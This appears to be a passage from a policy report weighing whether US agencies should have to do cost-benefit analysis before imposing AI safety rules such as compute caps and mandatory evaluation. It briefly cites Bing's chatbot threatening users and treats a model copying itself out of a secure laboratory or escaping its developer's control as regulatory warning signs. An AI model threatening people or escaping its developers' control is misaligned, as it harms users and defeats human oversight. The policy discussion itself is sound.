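A duty to analyse is worth having if the improvement in rules outweighs the harm from delay. US agencies have had to analyse their major rules since 1981. The analysis seems to change the details of rules more often than the decision to adopt them, and it accounts for less of the delay than critics often assume. But most of those rules dealt with dangers such as air pollution and unsafe workplaces, which changed little during a two-year wait, while the dangers from AI might change much more in that time.

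### The case for the duty

Officials who regulate a dangerous technology have a stronger incentive to prevent harm than to allow benefits. If an agency permits a model that kills people, the victims' families can testify before Congress, but if it blocks a model that would have helped to find a cancer drug, the patients who die will never know what they lost. A duty to analyse requires the agency to write down both losses.

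Some of the side effects may reduce safety. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepted in August that losing control of frontier AI is a serious danger, but argued that pausing AI development would eventually let attackers catch up with defenders' technology. An agency required to answer this argument would need to estimate how far ahead defenders were and where attackers got their technology. If attackers mostly used models that the leading companies had released, a pause would slow them too.

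The duty also forces an agency to compare alternatives. Cato's alternative was to build better test environments so that developers could contain their models more reliably. An agency choosing only between a compute cap and no cap might never consider that. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) argues that people have found better solutions than shutting down innovation. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) predicts a presidential veto of heavy-handed bills and identifies an opening for light-touch rules that address the main concerns. These are claims that a lighter measure would do nearly as well. A fair comparison could also go against them, if the lighter measure turned out to be cheap because it did very little.

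*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people too often debate AI regulation without mentioning trade-offs, and gives the call for a global pause in training as an example. This is a fair criticism of some campaigners but not of Scher and colleagues, who list the drawbacks of their own proposal.

An agency would also have to examine whether a rule favours the leading companies. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a scientist at an institute whose model he puts six months behind the leaders, says that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects in particular to a slowdown that companies arrange privately. A duty on agencies would not cover such a deal, and four customers have instead sued Anthropic,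 OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of breaking antitrust law.

Exemptions for small companies need checking too. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, apply some of their provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether this spares them the burden. A larger customer might, for example, insist that a startup meet the same requirements. An agency could find out by asking startups what they have spent on meeting them.

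Finally, published estimates let other people check the agency's work. In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the predicted costs of 28 rules with their actual costs. The forecasts of total cost had been too high for 14 rules and too low for three. The agencies had also often overestimated how much the rules would achieve, so some forecasts of benefits were probably too high. If a regulator imposed a compute cap without any forecast, nobody would have a prediction to compare with the result.

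### The case against

Critics of the duty fear that it gives opponents of regulation a respectable way to stall. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how industries used demands for more evidence to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. The 2025 paper prints his words beside quotes from a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter against a Californian AI bill, for readers to guess which quote came from which source.

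The guessing game shows how alike the arguments sound, but doesn't show that the 2024 letter was wrong. People resisting a false alarm would have asked for evidence in the same words. The history is better evidence about motives. S. J. Green, who helped British American Tobacco delay action as its head of research, later wrote that "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

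Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence understates the danger. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Unprecedented disasters also don't appear in the record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. In addition, AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 17 signatories of a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had business affiliations that the article did not list.

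Waiting may not produce the missing evidence. If a legislature rejects a duty to report incidents because few incidents are on record, it will have little more evidence the following year. Casper and colleagues therefore treat ignorance as a reason to adopt what they call process regulation, which governs how developers work. They list 15 such measures, including registration, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of them as of February 2025.

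These critics take a different view of substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They also write that rules preventing certain uses of a model would need "careful cost-benefit analysis". A compute cap restricts developers more than most substantive rules do, so these critics come close to endorsing an impact analysis for it.

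They consider the possible harm from requiring registration above a compute threshold practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That judgment is itself a small cost-benefit analysis, and probably a correct one. Mandatory evaluation is harder to classify. A duty to test and publish the results is a process rule, but it becomes a substantive one once a regulator can block the model.

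### Analysis is not the same as proof

The tobacco companies wanted proof that smoking caused cancer. An impact analysis doesn't require proof, because an analyst can multiply the harm by the chance that it is real. An official in 1965 who saw only a 50% chance that smoking caused lung cancer would still have found a warning label well worth the cost. A duty to analyse would have weakened the industry's case, provided the official could count a harm that was only probable.

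The investor Martin Casado, in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, says that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand what risks AI adds beyond those of other computer systems. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues ask for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful. If they are right, an agency could study a compute cap forever without showing that it passes a strict net-benefit test.

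Advocates of light regulation can also set an impossible standard for how well people must understand AI's benefits before regulating it. Londono warns in a newspaper article against rigid rules that could smother AI before people fully understand its benefits. Nobody fully understood the benefits of electricity for decades, so by this standard such rules might have to wait decades too. A safety campaigner who wanted developers to wait until they fully understood the risks would make the same mistake.

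The International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Its 2025 edition explains that AI capabilities can advance in sudden leaps. If governments act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared and some protections may no longer be possible. The report mentions two partial solutions: measures that take effect only when certain warning signs appear, and rules that make developers show that a model is safe before release. Both still require judgement, because someone has to choose the warning signs and decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

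### Does the analysis change the rule?

The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the research in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had not affected regulatory decisions much. Jerry Ellig and colleagues were slightly more positive in 2012, writing that analysis rarely if ever dictated an agency's decision, occasionally affected something important, and more often had smaller effects.

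One reason is that agencies often decide first and analyse afterwards. Cecot and Hahn reported in 2020 that agencies had completed some analyses after the rule was final. Many other analyses are a few pages of general discussion, which give OIRA's staff little to work with. Perhaps fewer than 15% of rules reach OIRA with an analysis good enough to inform the rule, but that figure is a guess.

Early, careful analysis can change a rule substantially. The Reagan administration, which wanted fewer rules, took office in 1981 intending to loosen the limits on lead in petrol. EPA's economists then estimated that cutting lead by about 90% would bring benefits worth several times the cost, mostly by protecting children's health and reducing engine wear. Their analysis helped lead the agency to order the cut in 1985.

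OIRA has more influence over narrow technical rules than over broad ones, because economists can calculate the effects of a small change in a number. A compute cap seems to be a narrow rule. OIRA's staff could ask what the country would gain or lose if the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, although the department would still not know how dangerous the affected training runs were. A vague duty to manage catastrophic risk would be even harder to analyse, so OIRA might well leave it alone.

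Research of this kind probably misses some effects, because researchers cannot count rules that nobody proposed. An agency may drop a poor idea because its staff know they could never defend the figures, but it could also drop a good one for the same reason. This would be most likely for rules meant to prevent AI catastrophes, where staff know from the start that they will struggle to estimate the benefits.

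### Withdrawals and lawsuits

OIRA rarely stops a rule openly. Susan Dudley, who once ran the office, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during review and that OIRA sent back fewer than 1%. Some withdrawn rules return later in another form, and an agency may withdraw a rule for political reasons unrelated to its analysis. OIRA can also weaken a rule without stopping it. That might matter more for a compute cap, since a cap set above every planned training run would not restrict any of them.

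The president can dismiss OIRA's head, so the head cannot delay a rule the president favours for long because its analysis is weak. Administrations have also used the office differently. Under George W. Bush, OIRA for a time returned rules with poor analyses outright, which it has seldom done before or since.

Courts stop more rules than OIRA does. Almost every major rule is challenged, and agencies lose roughly 30% of the challenges. If 6% of rules fail at OIRA and 30% of the rest fail in court, about 66% survive both. But these averages cover many kinds of rule, and most lawsuits are decided on procedure or the agency's legal power to act. Administrative lawyers have the impression that few are decided on the substance of a cost-benefit analysis, though nobody seems to have a reliable count. If one in five losses were, courts would strike down about 6% of rules because of a poor analysis.

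Judges can be lenient when a rule's benefits are hard to measure. They upheld a rule requiring financial companies to supply data to help prevent another crisis, although the agency described the benefits without quantifying them. Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, thinks even a rule costing $600 million might be upheld on that basis. A duty to report training runs closely resembles the financial data rule. A compute cap costing $50 billion a year would be much harder to defend in court without measured benefits.

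Two cases show how much damage a demanding standard of analysis can do. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most products containing asbestos, a mineral that causes cancer, and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The law at the time required EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection, and the court found that EPA had not properly analysed less burdensome alternatives. EPA did not ban the last form of asbestos still in use until 2024, after Congress had changed the law. In 2011 another appeals court struck down a rule on electing company directors because the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly assessed its economic effects.

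The asbestos law came close to imposing a strict net-benefit test, with the burden of proof on the regulator. Critics of the duty could reasonably say that a similar requirement for AI would have a similar result. Supporters of a milder duty can reply that EPA lost because of one law's wording, and that Executive Order 12866 gives nobody a right to sue.

Most of these court figures date from before June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Until then, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency that based a compute cap on an old law written for another purpose would be more likely to lose in court, even with an excellent analysis.

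*Loper Bright* did not directly change how judges review an agency's analysis. The Court wrote that judges should still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Its other decisions are mixed. The day before *Loper Bright*, it suspended an EPA plan on smog because the agency had not adequately answered one objection, but in 2025 it told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews. It is too early to say whether courts now require a better cost-benefit analysis than they did in 2023.

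### How long rules take

Major rules take a long time to issue, but OIRA's review is usually a small part of that time. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, with a range of one to almost 14 years. Between 1994 and 2011, OIRA reviews lasted about 50 days on average. Two reviews of that length would be about 7% of four years.

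Some reviews are delayed for political reasons. The average review by OIRA, the White House office that checks agencies' rules, rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013. Senior agency officials told Curtis Copeland, who studied the delays for a federal advisory body, that the White House had held back controversial rules before the 2012 election. OIRA kept a proposed rule on silica dust, which damages workers' lungs, for about two and a half years, longer than economists needed to check the figures.

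The time spent on the analysis is harder to separate from the rest of the time it takes to make a rule. Engineers, lawyers and economists often work on a rule at the same time, so dropping the economic analysis might not make it much faster. Between 1981 and 2010, the workplace safety agency OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. GAO blamed the number of required procedures, changing priorities and the strict standard that courts apply to OSHA's evidence. An impact analysis is one of those procedures, but OSHA also has to inspect workplaces, consult small businesses and hold hearings.

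Legal scholars use the term "ossification" for the theory that such procedures have made agencies almost unable to act. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested it on a large set of federal rules in 2010 and found only mixed and fairly weak support. Agencies still issued many rules, and most did not take very long. But an average across all rules includes many routine ones, and a compute cap would be more like the rules on asbestos or silica.

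### Six doublings

AI developers move much faster than this. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task frontier AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, the length would double six times in two years. If AI could handle a one-hour task when the agency began drafting its rule, it could handle a 64-hour task by the time the agency finished two years later. Over the four years that GAO found typical, the length would double 12 times, a 4,096-fold increase, although the trend is not a reliable guide that far ahead.

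Removing OIRA's review would not solve the problem. If the office used its full 90 days twice, its reviews would take about six months of the two years, during which the task length would grow by a factor of about 2.8. Without the reviews, the process would still take about 18 months, enough for the task length to grow by a factor of about 23. To keep up with AI, a regulator has to speed up the whole process or adopt rules that adjust to new conditions.

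A 64-fold increase in task length does not mean 64 times the danger, because some dangers may appear suddenly at a certain level of ability and better AI may also help with defence. But an agency that measures the risks of today's models could easily be describing systems that hardly anyone still uses when the rule takes effect.

A passage on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that the government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with almost no further preparation and little setup time. That may be right in practical terms, but officials would still need a legal basis that survived *Loper Bright*.

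Whether an analysis justifies the wait depends on the chance that it improves the rule, the size of the improvement and how long the rule lasts. Suppose a cap costs $50 billion a year and prevents $80 billion a year in expected harm. Its net benefit is $30 billion a year, so a six-month delay loses $15 billion. Suppose also that comparing alternatives gives the agency a one-in-five chance of finding a version worth $20 billion a year more. If the rule lasts five years, the expected gain is 0.2 × 20 × 5 = $20 billion, so the analysis is worth the delay. If better algorithms make the rule useless after two years, the expected gain is only $8 billion, which is less than the delay loses.

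This leaves out the chance that the agency finds the cap does more harm than good and drops it, which would make the analysis more valuable. The size of the danger also matters a great deal. In the earlier example of a cap that lowered the yearly chance of every American dying by 0.03 percentage points, the expected benefit was about $1.3 trillion a year, so six months without it would cost more than $600 billion. Savings on compliance could not make up for that, but a better version of the cap could if it removed much more of the risk. Many disagreements about the duty probably come from different views of how dangerous the next few years will be.

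### Who supplies the evidence?

Much of the evidence in an analysis comes from outside the agency, so the duty could give influence to whoever has the most information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined who cites what in public comments on federal AI policy. They collected 2,664 comments of at least two pages on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, then used a language model to extract the citations. Most of the shorter comments they excluded came from individuals.

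Businesses cited sources less than any group except individuals. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, which may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

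Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own research more than other groups did, but they found no reliable difference between the groups. 38 commenters, including universities, civil society groups and companies, produced 55% of the self-citations. About 42% of all the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, which had not yet gone through peer review. That is normal in a fast-moving field, but it leaves an agency to judge much of the research for itself.

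Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone. Their citation counts are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because they omit what companies know about their own costs. A developer that tells the Commerce Department a cap would cost it $10 billion relies on its own accounts and has nothing to cite. Tran and colleagues also did not measure the citations' effect, and they note that companies have other advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

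They see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and the small amount of evidence in its comments. This is awkward for companies that make such calls, although they may not always be the same companies that comment.

Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it changed nothing in the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite the comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, to protect themselves in court. The duty to respond to comments may therefore produce many pages that explain a decision but do little to change it. However, changing the text in a third of cases is still a good deal of influence if the comment concerns the level of a cap.

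Companies also hold most of the evidence about danger, such as internal test results and accident reports, and they have less reason to volunteer it than to disclose their costs. An agency that analysed a cap without the power to demand this evidence would probably have detailed figures on costs but only published research on danger.

### Does the duty bind deregulation?

An even-handed duty would also apply to repeals. Executive Order 12866 covers them, and courts require agencies to justify them. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *State Farm* that the government could not drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars without a reasoned explanation. It faulted the agency for not even considering a requirement for airbags alone.

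In practice, the duty has often been weaker for repeals. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Trump’s New “10-Out, 1-In” Executive Order*, many actions of the first Trump administration passed OIRA in a few days, some with sloppy cost-benefit analyses. The center campaigns for stronger regulation, but others reached similar conclusions. Richard Revesz, who later ran OIRA, described the analysis of that period as "twisted and deformed beyond recognition". When the administration loosened limits on greenhouse gases from cars, one of its calculations implied that cheaper cars would reduce demand for cars.

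Judges made up for some of this. By one measure, the first Trump administration lost about 90% of the challenges to its regulatory actions, three times the usual rate. Many of those losses resulted from skipped procedures, and only some concerned analysis. They still suggest that a president who controls OIRA can relax the duty more easily within the executive branch than in court.

The current rules favour repeal even more strongly. Because the ten-for-one order counts only costs, repealing a compute cap that cost $50 billion a year would count as a saving of up to $50 billion, even if the cap had prevented $80 billion in expected harm. In April 2025 President Trump also told agencies to repeal rules they considered plainly unlawful, and to do so without public comment where the law allowed. The Center for Progressive Reform complains that he restored the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 without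 public comment or peer review, although the edition he withdrew had gone through both under Biden. The 2003 edition had also gone through both, but two decades earlier.

A government can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. The Commerce Department did this with the AI Diffusion Rule, leaving the formal repeal for later, and published no estimate of what the country would gain or lose. The European Commission was somewhat more thorough when it proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, but it also did not carry out a full impact assessment.

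Supporters of AI mandates could use this record to argue against the duty, since the duty seems to delay new protections more than it delays their repeal. But they might also want the duty, because a department that had published a careful estimate of a cap's benefits would find it harder to explain to a judge, a few years later, why those benefits no longer counted.

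## Which form of the requirement suits which measure?

The Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to take companies 5,000 hours a year, worth about $500,000. The compute cap in the break-even examples costs $50 billion. An analysis thorough enough for the cap could easily cost more than a year of reporting, so it makes little sense to require the same study for both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already treats safety demands differently depending on their purpose. It must justify the cost of most new demands on existing plants, but not of those needed for adequate protection of the public.

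### The nuclear backfit rule

A backfit is a change that the NRC requires at a nuclear plant it has already approved. GAO reviewed the backfit rule after the NRC rewrote it in 1985 and found that people had disagreed about what counted as a backfit. The new version settled this by covering both new regulations and new staff interpretations of old ones. Otherwise an inspector could impose an expensive change outside the rule by reinterpreting an old regulation.

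eCFR's *Backfitting*, in its current text, requires the NRC to make two findings before it orders a backfit. The change must substantially increase the overall protection of the public or national security, and this increase must justify the direct and indirect costs at the plant. A $100,000 change with benefits of $150,000 would pass a net-benefit test, but it could fail this one because the gain is not substantial enough. The NRC considers the cost of downtime, the burden on its own staff, and whether added complexity might make the plant less safe.

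Neither finding is necessary if a plant is breaking its licence or existing rules, or if the change is needed for adequate protection. In the second case the NRC must order the change whatever it costs, and it can also redefine what level of protection is adequate without analysing the cost. It still has to document its reasons, but can do so afterwards if the change is urgent. If there are several ways to reach adequate protection, the plant's owner can normally choose among them, but if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may take cost into account.

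A federal appeals court threw out the 1985 version of the rule in 1987 because it seemed to let the NRC weigh costs when deciding what protection was adequate. The commission issued the present version in 1988. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it ordered American plants to prepare backup cooling for extreme events and classed this as adequate protection. Its staff later recommended filters for the emergency vents of some older reactors, although the benefits they could quantify were smaller than the costs. The commissioners never required the filters. Both measures were meant for very rare accidents, so the choice of category mattered a great deal.

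The test may become stricter. In 2026, the NRC proposed a rule in response to a presidential order to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once construction has begun. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, greater standardisation would no longer count as a reason to change a certified design.

### What an AI version would have to define

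An AI backfit rule would need to define what the government had already approved. Nuclear plants have construction permits and operating licences, but frontier models have neither. If the rule protected existing models, it would not cover a compute cap, because a cap applies to models that nobody has trained yet. If it protected existing data centres, their owners could argue that a cap prevented them from using chips they had bought legally. If it protected registered companies, almost any new demand on them would count as a backfit.

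In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies rather than models, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. They point out that it is hard to say how much compute went into a model. An agency must decide whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data or to restart a failed run. Changing either decision could make a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP apply to more models without changing the number. The NRC's definition of a backfit would cover such a change because it includes new interpretations by staff.

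The definition of adequate protection would matter even more. Suppose Congress borrowed the British nuclear limit and declared protection inadequate if an AI system exposed the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. Anyone who accepted Ord's estimate of about 1 in 1,000 a year would conclude that the regulator had to act regardless of cost. If Congress instead treated protection as adequate whenever a developer followed its own published safety plan, a cap would almost never be exempt from the cost test. The test would apply to most AI mandates only under this second definition. Congress should probably write the definition itself, because an agency that wrote it could decide whether the test applied to its own rules.

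The rule would also need to define "substantial". The cap in the earlier example removed 30% of a catastrophic risk, which surely qualifies. A duty to report incidents reduces risk only if somebody acts on the reports, so it might not qualify even if it cost very little. The NRC avoids this problem by handling requests for information under a separate rule.

Finally, Congress would have to decide what companies may do while the agency completes its analysis. The NRC does not delay a licence because a backfit analysis is unfinished. That is reasonable for a plant that already meets strict standards, but an AI developer under the same rule could train several generations of models before the agency finished.

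### A full net-benefit test

The backfit rule requires the benefits to justify the costs. A stricter law could require an agency to show that the benefits exceed the costs. The Energy Department has a similar requirement for appliance efficiency standards, where it must determine whether a standard's benefits exceed its burdens. The department can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses and look up the price.

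No comparable evidence exists for a compute cap, so a strict judge would probably strike the cap down. A lenient judge might accept a guessed probability, but the result would then depend on whose guess the agency used.

Mandatory evaluation would have a better chance because it costs less. Ten evaluations at $10 million each would cost $100 million a year. At $13 million per life, they would justify that cost by lowering the yearly chance of a million-death catastrophe by 1 in 130,000. The agency could not prove that reduction, but it could cite dangerous abilities that earlier tests had found and developers had then restricted. If the agency could also block releases, the impact analysis would have to include the cost of blocking models that turned out to be safe.

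### Publishing an analysis without a pass mark

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. An agency can still approve a harmful project if it has described the harm properly. A similar requirement for AI safety mandates would not block a compute cap merely because nobody could quantify the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

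The environmental law also shows how slow this can become. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a 2014 GAO report that found the average environmental impact statement took 1,675 days and cost between $250,000 and $2 million. The money is trivial compared with the cost of a cap, but the wait is more than four and a half years. If a cap had a net benefit of $30 billion a year, as in the earlier example of a six-month delay, waiting that long would forgo almost $140 billion of that benefit.

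Environmental impact statements are probably long partly because opponents can sue over anything the agency left out, so its staff include everything. In 2023 Congress normally limited them to two years and 150 pages. A similar requirement for AI measures would need a much shorter deadline and a rule that small omissions do not invalidate the measure. For mandatory evaluation, a few pages based on developers' invoices might be enough, provided the agency updated them each year. For a compute cap, the main danger is that the agency would publish a poor analysis and adopt the cap it had already chosen.

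### Break-even or cost-effectiveness analysis only

An agency could also skip the estimate of total benefits. The Department of Homeland Security has often done this for rules against terrorism. It calculates how many attacks a rule would have to prevent to be worth its cost, because it cannot estimate how many would otherwise occur. The official in charge of a compute cap costing $50 billion would have to sign a statement that the cap could plausibly lower the yearly chance of a million-death catastrophe by 0.38 percentage points, and explain how.

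A break-even figure can make a cap look worthwhile even if a cheaper rule would do nearly as well, so the agency should also compare the cost-effectiveness of the two. Suppose mandatory evaluation costs $1 billion a year and removes 0.2 percentage points of risk, while a cap costs $50 billion and removes 0.3. The cap falls short of break-even and costs $49 billion more for an extra 0.1 points. But if the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, that extra 0.1 points would be worth $1.3 trillion and the cap would be the better choice.

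Cost-effectiveness analysis works badly if the analyst chooses the wrong goal. A waiting period might be the cheapest way to delay superintelligence by four months, but the delay helps little if nobody uses it to make AI safer. The analysis also leaves out a measure's effect on other goals, such as preventing the concentration of power in a few companies. It suits mandatory evaluation fairly well, because an agency can compare how many known dangerous abilities different tests detect for the same money.

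### Acting first and analysing later

The backfit rule lets the NRC order an urgent change and document its reasons afterwards. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, can similarly issue an emergency standard against a grave danger without the usual public comments, but is then supposed to replace it with a permanent standard within six months.

The US government has already acted quickly against AI models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic suspended access to two models on June 12, 2026, because of export controls, and restored it on July 1, after the government lifted the restrictions. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models* describes the order as a limit on foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have advanced hacking abilities. A full impact analysis would have taken far longer than the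 suspension lasted.

An emergency compute cap could work the same way. The Commerce Department might impose it for a year, publish an analysis after six months, and let the cap expire unless the analysis supported an extension. This would preserve much of the option value of waiting for evidence. Mandatory evaluation seldom needs this procedure because the government can prepare the tests in advance, but an emergency order to test one alarming model might need it.

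The difficult part is deciding what happens to the cap if the analysis is late. Developers have a reason to obstruct the study if the cap would expire without it, while the department has a reason not to finish if the cap would continue. A single short extension would limit both problems. Developers might also buy chips during the cap and start very large training runs the day it ended, so the department would need to say well beforehand whether it planned to extend the cap. Officials who have already imposed a cap will also be tempted to write an analysis that defends it.

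Expiry dates are becoming more common in safety regulation, though not always to limit emergency powers. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the NRC proposed conditional expiry dates for several rules it considered obsolete, following a presidential order that aimed to end certain regulations within five years. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the rulemaking as completed, dated January 8, 2026. One of the rules proposed for expiry requires designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the reactor. Nobody has ever flown an airliner into a reactor, which a regulator could take as evidence that the rule is unnecessary or as no evidence at all, and the same problem would arise with an expiring AI rule.

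Congress could also apply expiry dates to limits on the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would override state AI laws for only three years. If the federal rules proved too weak, the states could then act again without waiting for Congress to repeal the override.

### Rules that wait for a condition

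A government can also complete the analysis and adopt the rule, but delay when it takes effect until a specified event occurs. Under the Clean Air Act, states with polluted air must prepare extra measures that take effect automatically if they miss their targets. Amodei's proposal to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching gains in safety would work this way once an agency had chosen the levels.

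A costly measure can be much easier to justify if it applies only under certain conditions. In the earlier break-even example, a $50 billion cap removed 30% of a 1% yearly risk, or 0.3 percentage points, but had to remove 0.38 points to break even. Now suppose a warning sign, such as a model copying itself out of a secure laboratory, appears in one year out of ten, and nine-tenths of the risk falls in those years. In a year with the sign, the risk is 9% and the cap removes 2.7 points, about seven times the break-even amount. If only half the risk falls in those years, the cap is still easily justified when it applies, but it doesn't protect the public from the other half.

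Choosing the sign is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the dangerous properties of AI models remain unclear and contested, and that tests for them are unreliable. A compute threshold is easier to specify, but it can miss capable models. Shortly after California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. The smaller o1-mini was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but almost certainly used less compute than the threshold.

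O'Keefe and Frazier propose a different condition, an "automatability trigger", under which a duty begins only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. They say they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both think the trigger could reduce the cost of regulating too early. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Human experts now do most of the testing needed to comply, which a small company may not be able to afford.

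In their sample text, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify the covered models. The system could wrongly flag no more than 1% of safe models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would have to be available to every regulated company for at most $10,000 per test and produce a summary that people could check. All these figures are placeholders. Testing 30 models would cost at most $300,000, compared with about $7 million at the 2024 price of $235,000 per test.

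The accuracy requirement could delay the law for a long time. To be 95% confident that a system misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the department would have to test it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss, and there may never be that many. Researchers could train dangerous models for the purpose, but those might differ from the ones that appear by accident, and making them would be risky. Even a system that met the standard would raise many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. Among 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, it would on average flag about ten dangerous models and ten safe ones.

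O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities could arrive before the tools to automate compliance. They also warn that someone could use the testing system to train a model to design pathogens, by rewarding the model whenever the system judged it more dangerous. But the promise of a future market might encourage companies to build compliance tools sooner.

The trigger would suit mandatory evaluation and reporting, where most of the cost is skilled work on a computer. It would do little for a 60-day waiting period, because AI can't shorten a fixed delay. It would not suit a compute cap either. Software might monitor the chips cheaply, but most of the cap's cost is the lost value of the models it prohibits.

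### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have Congress decide in advance how much harm justifies stopping a model, and have a judge apply that standard to one model at a time. No agency would first have to weigh the costs and benefits of a general rule.

Under the bill described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models and report serious incidents, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review both the developers and the models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. Other federal agencies could not suspend it. The framework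 behind the bill covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The two thresholds are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths valued at $14.1 million each come to about $700 million.

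These levels measure harm but leave out its probability and the cost of preventing it. Suppose halting a model would cost $3 billion. If the model was certain to cause $1.1 billion in damage next week, the judge could halt it even though halting it would cost more than the damage. If the model had a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage within two years, halting it would prevent about $50 billion in expected damage, but the judge might not consider the risk imminent. The draft would therefore work better against dangers that somebody has already seen developing than against the improbable catastrophes that motivate most proposals for a cap.

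Stanciuc reports that critics consider the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing in the newsletter Transformer, objected that Anthropic's bill would make a model much harder to block and would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. But he also called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading AI companies had done, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but that would not change the levels of harm.

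A court hearing has advantages over an impact analysis because the judge would look at evidence about an actual model and the developer could answer it. But under Anthropic's draft, the model would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled, exposing the public to the danger if the government was right. UA.News describes a Senate proposal that reverses the order, so that the government would block a model first and the company would then challenge the decision in court. If the government was wrong, the company would lose revenue while it waited for a ruling.

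The draft gives the government no obvious way to impose a compute cap, since a judge would need evidence against a particular model. The draft is more useful for mandatory evaluation, because the tests would supply that evidence.

### Do duties that produce information deserve a lighter test?

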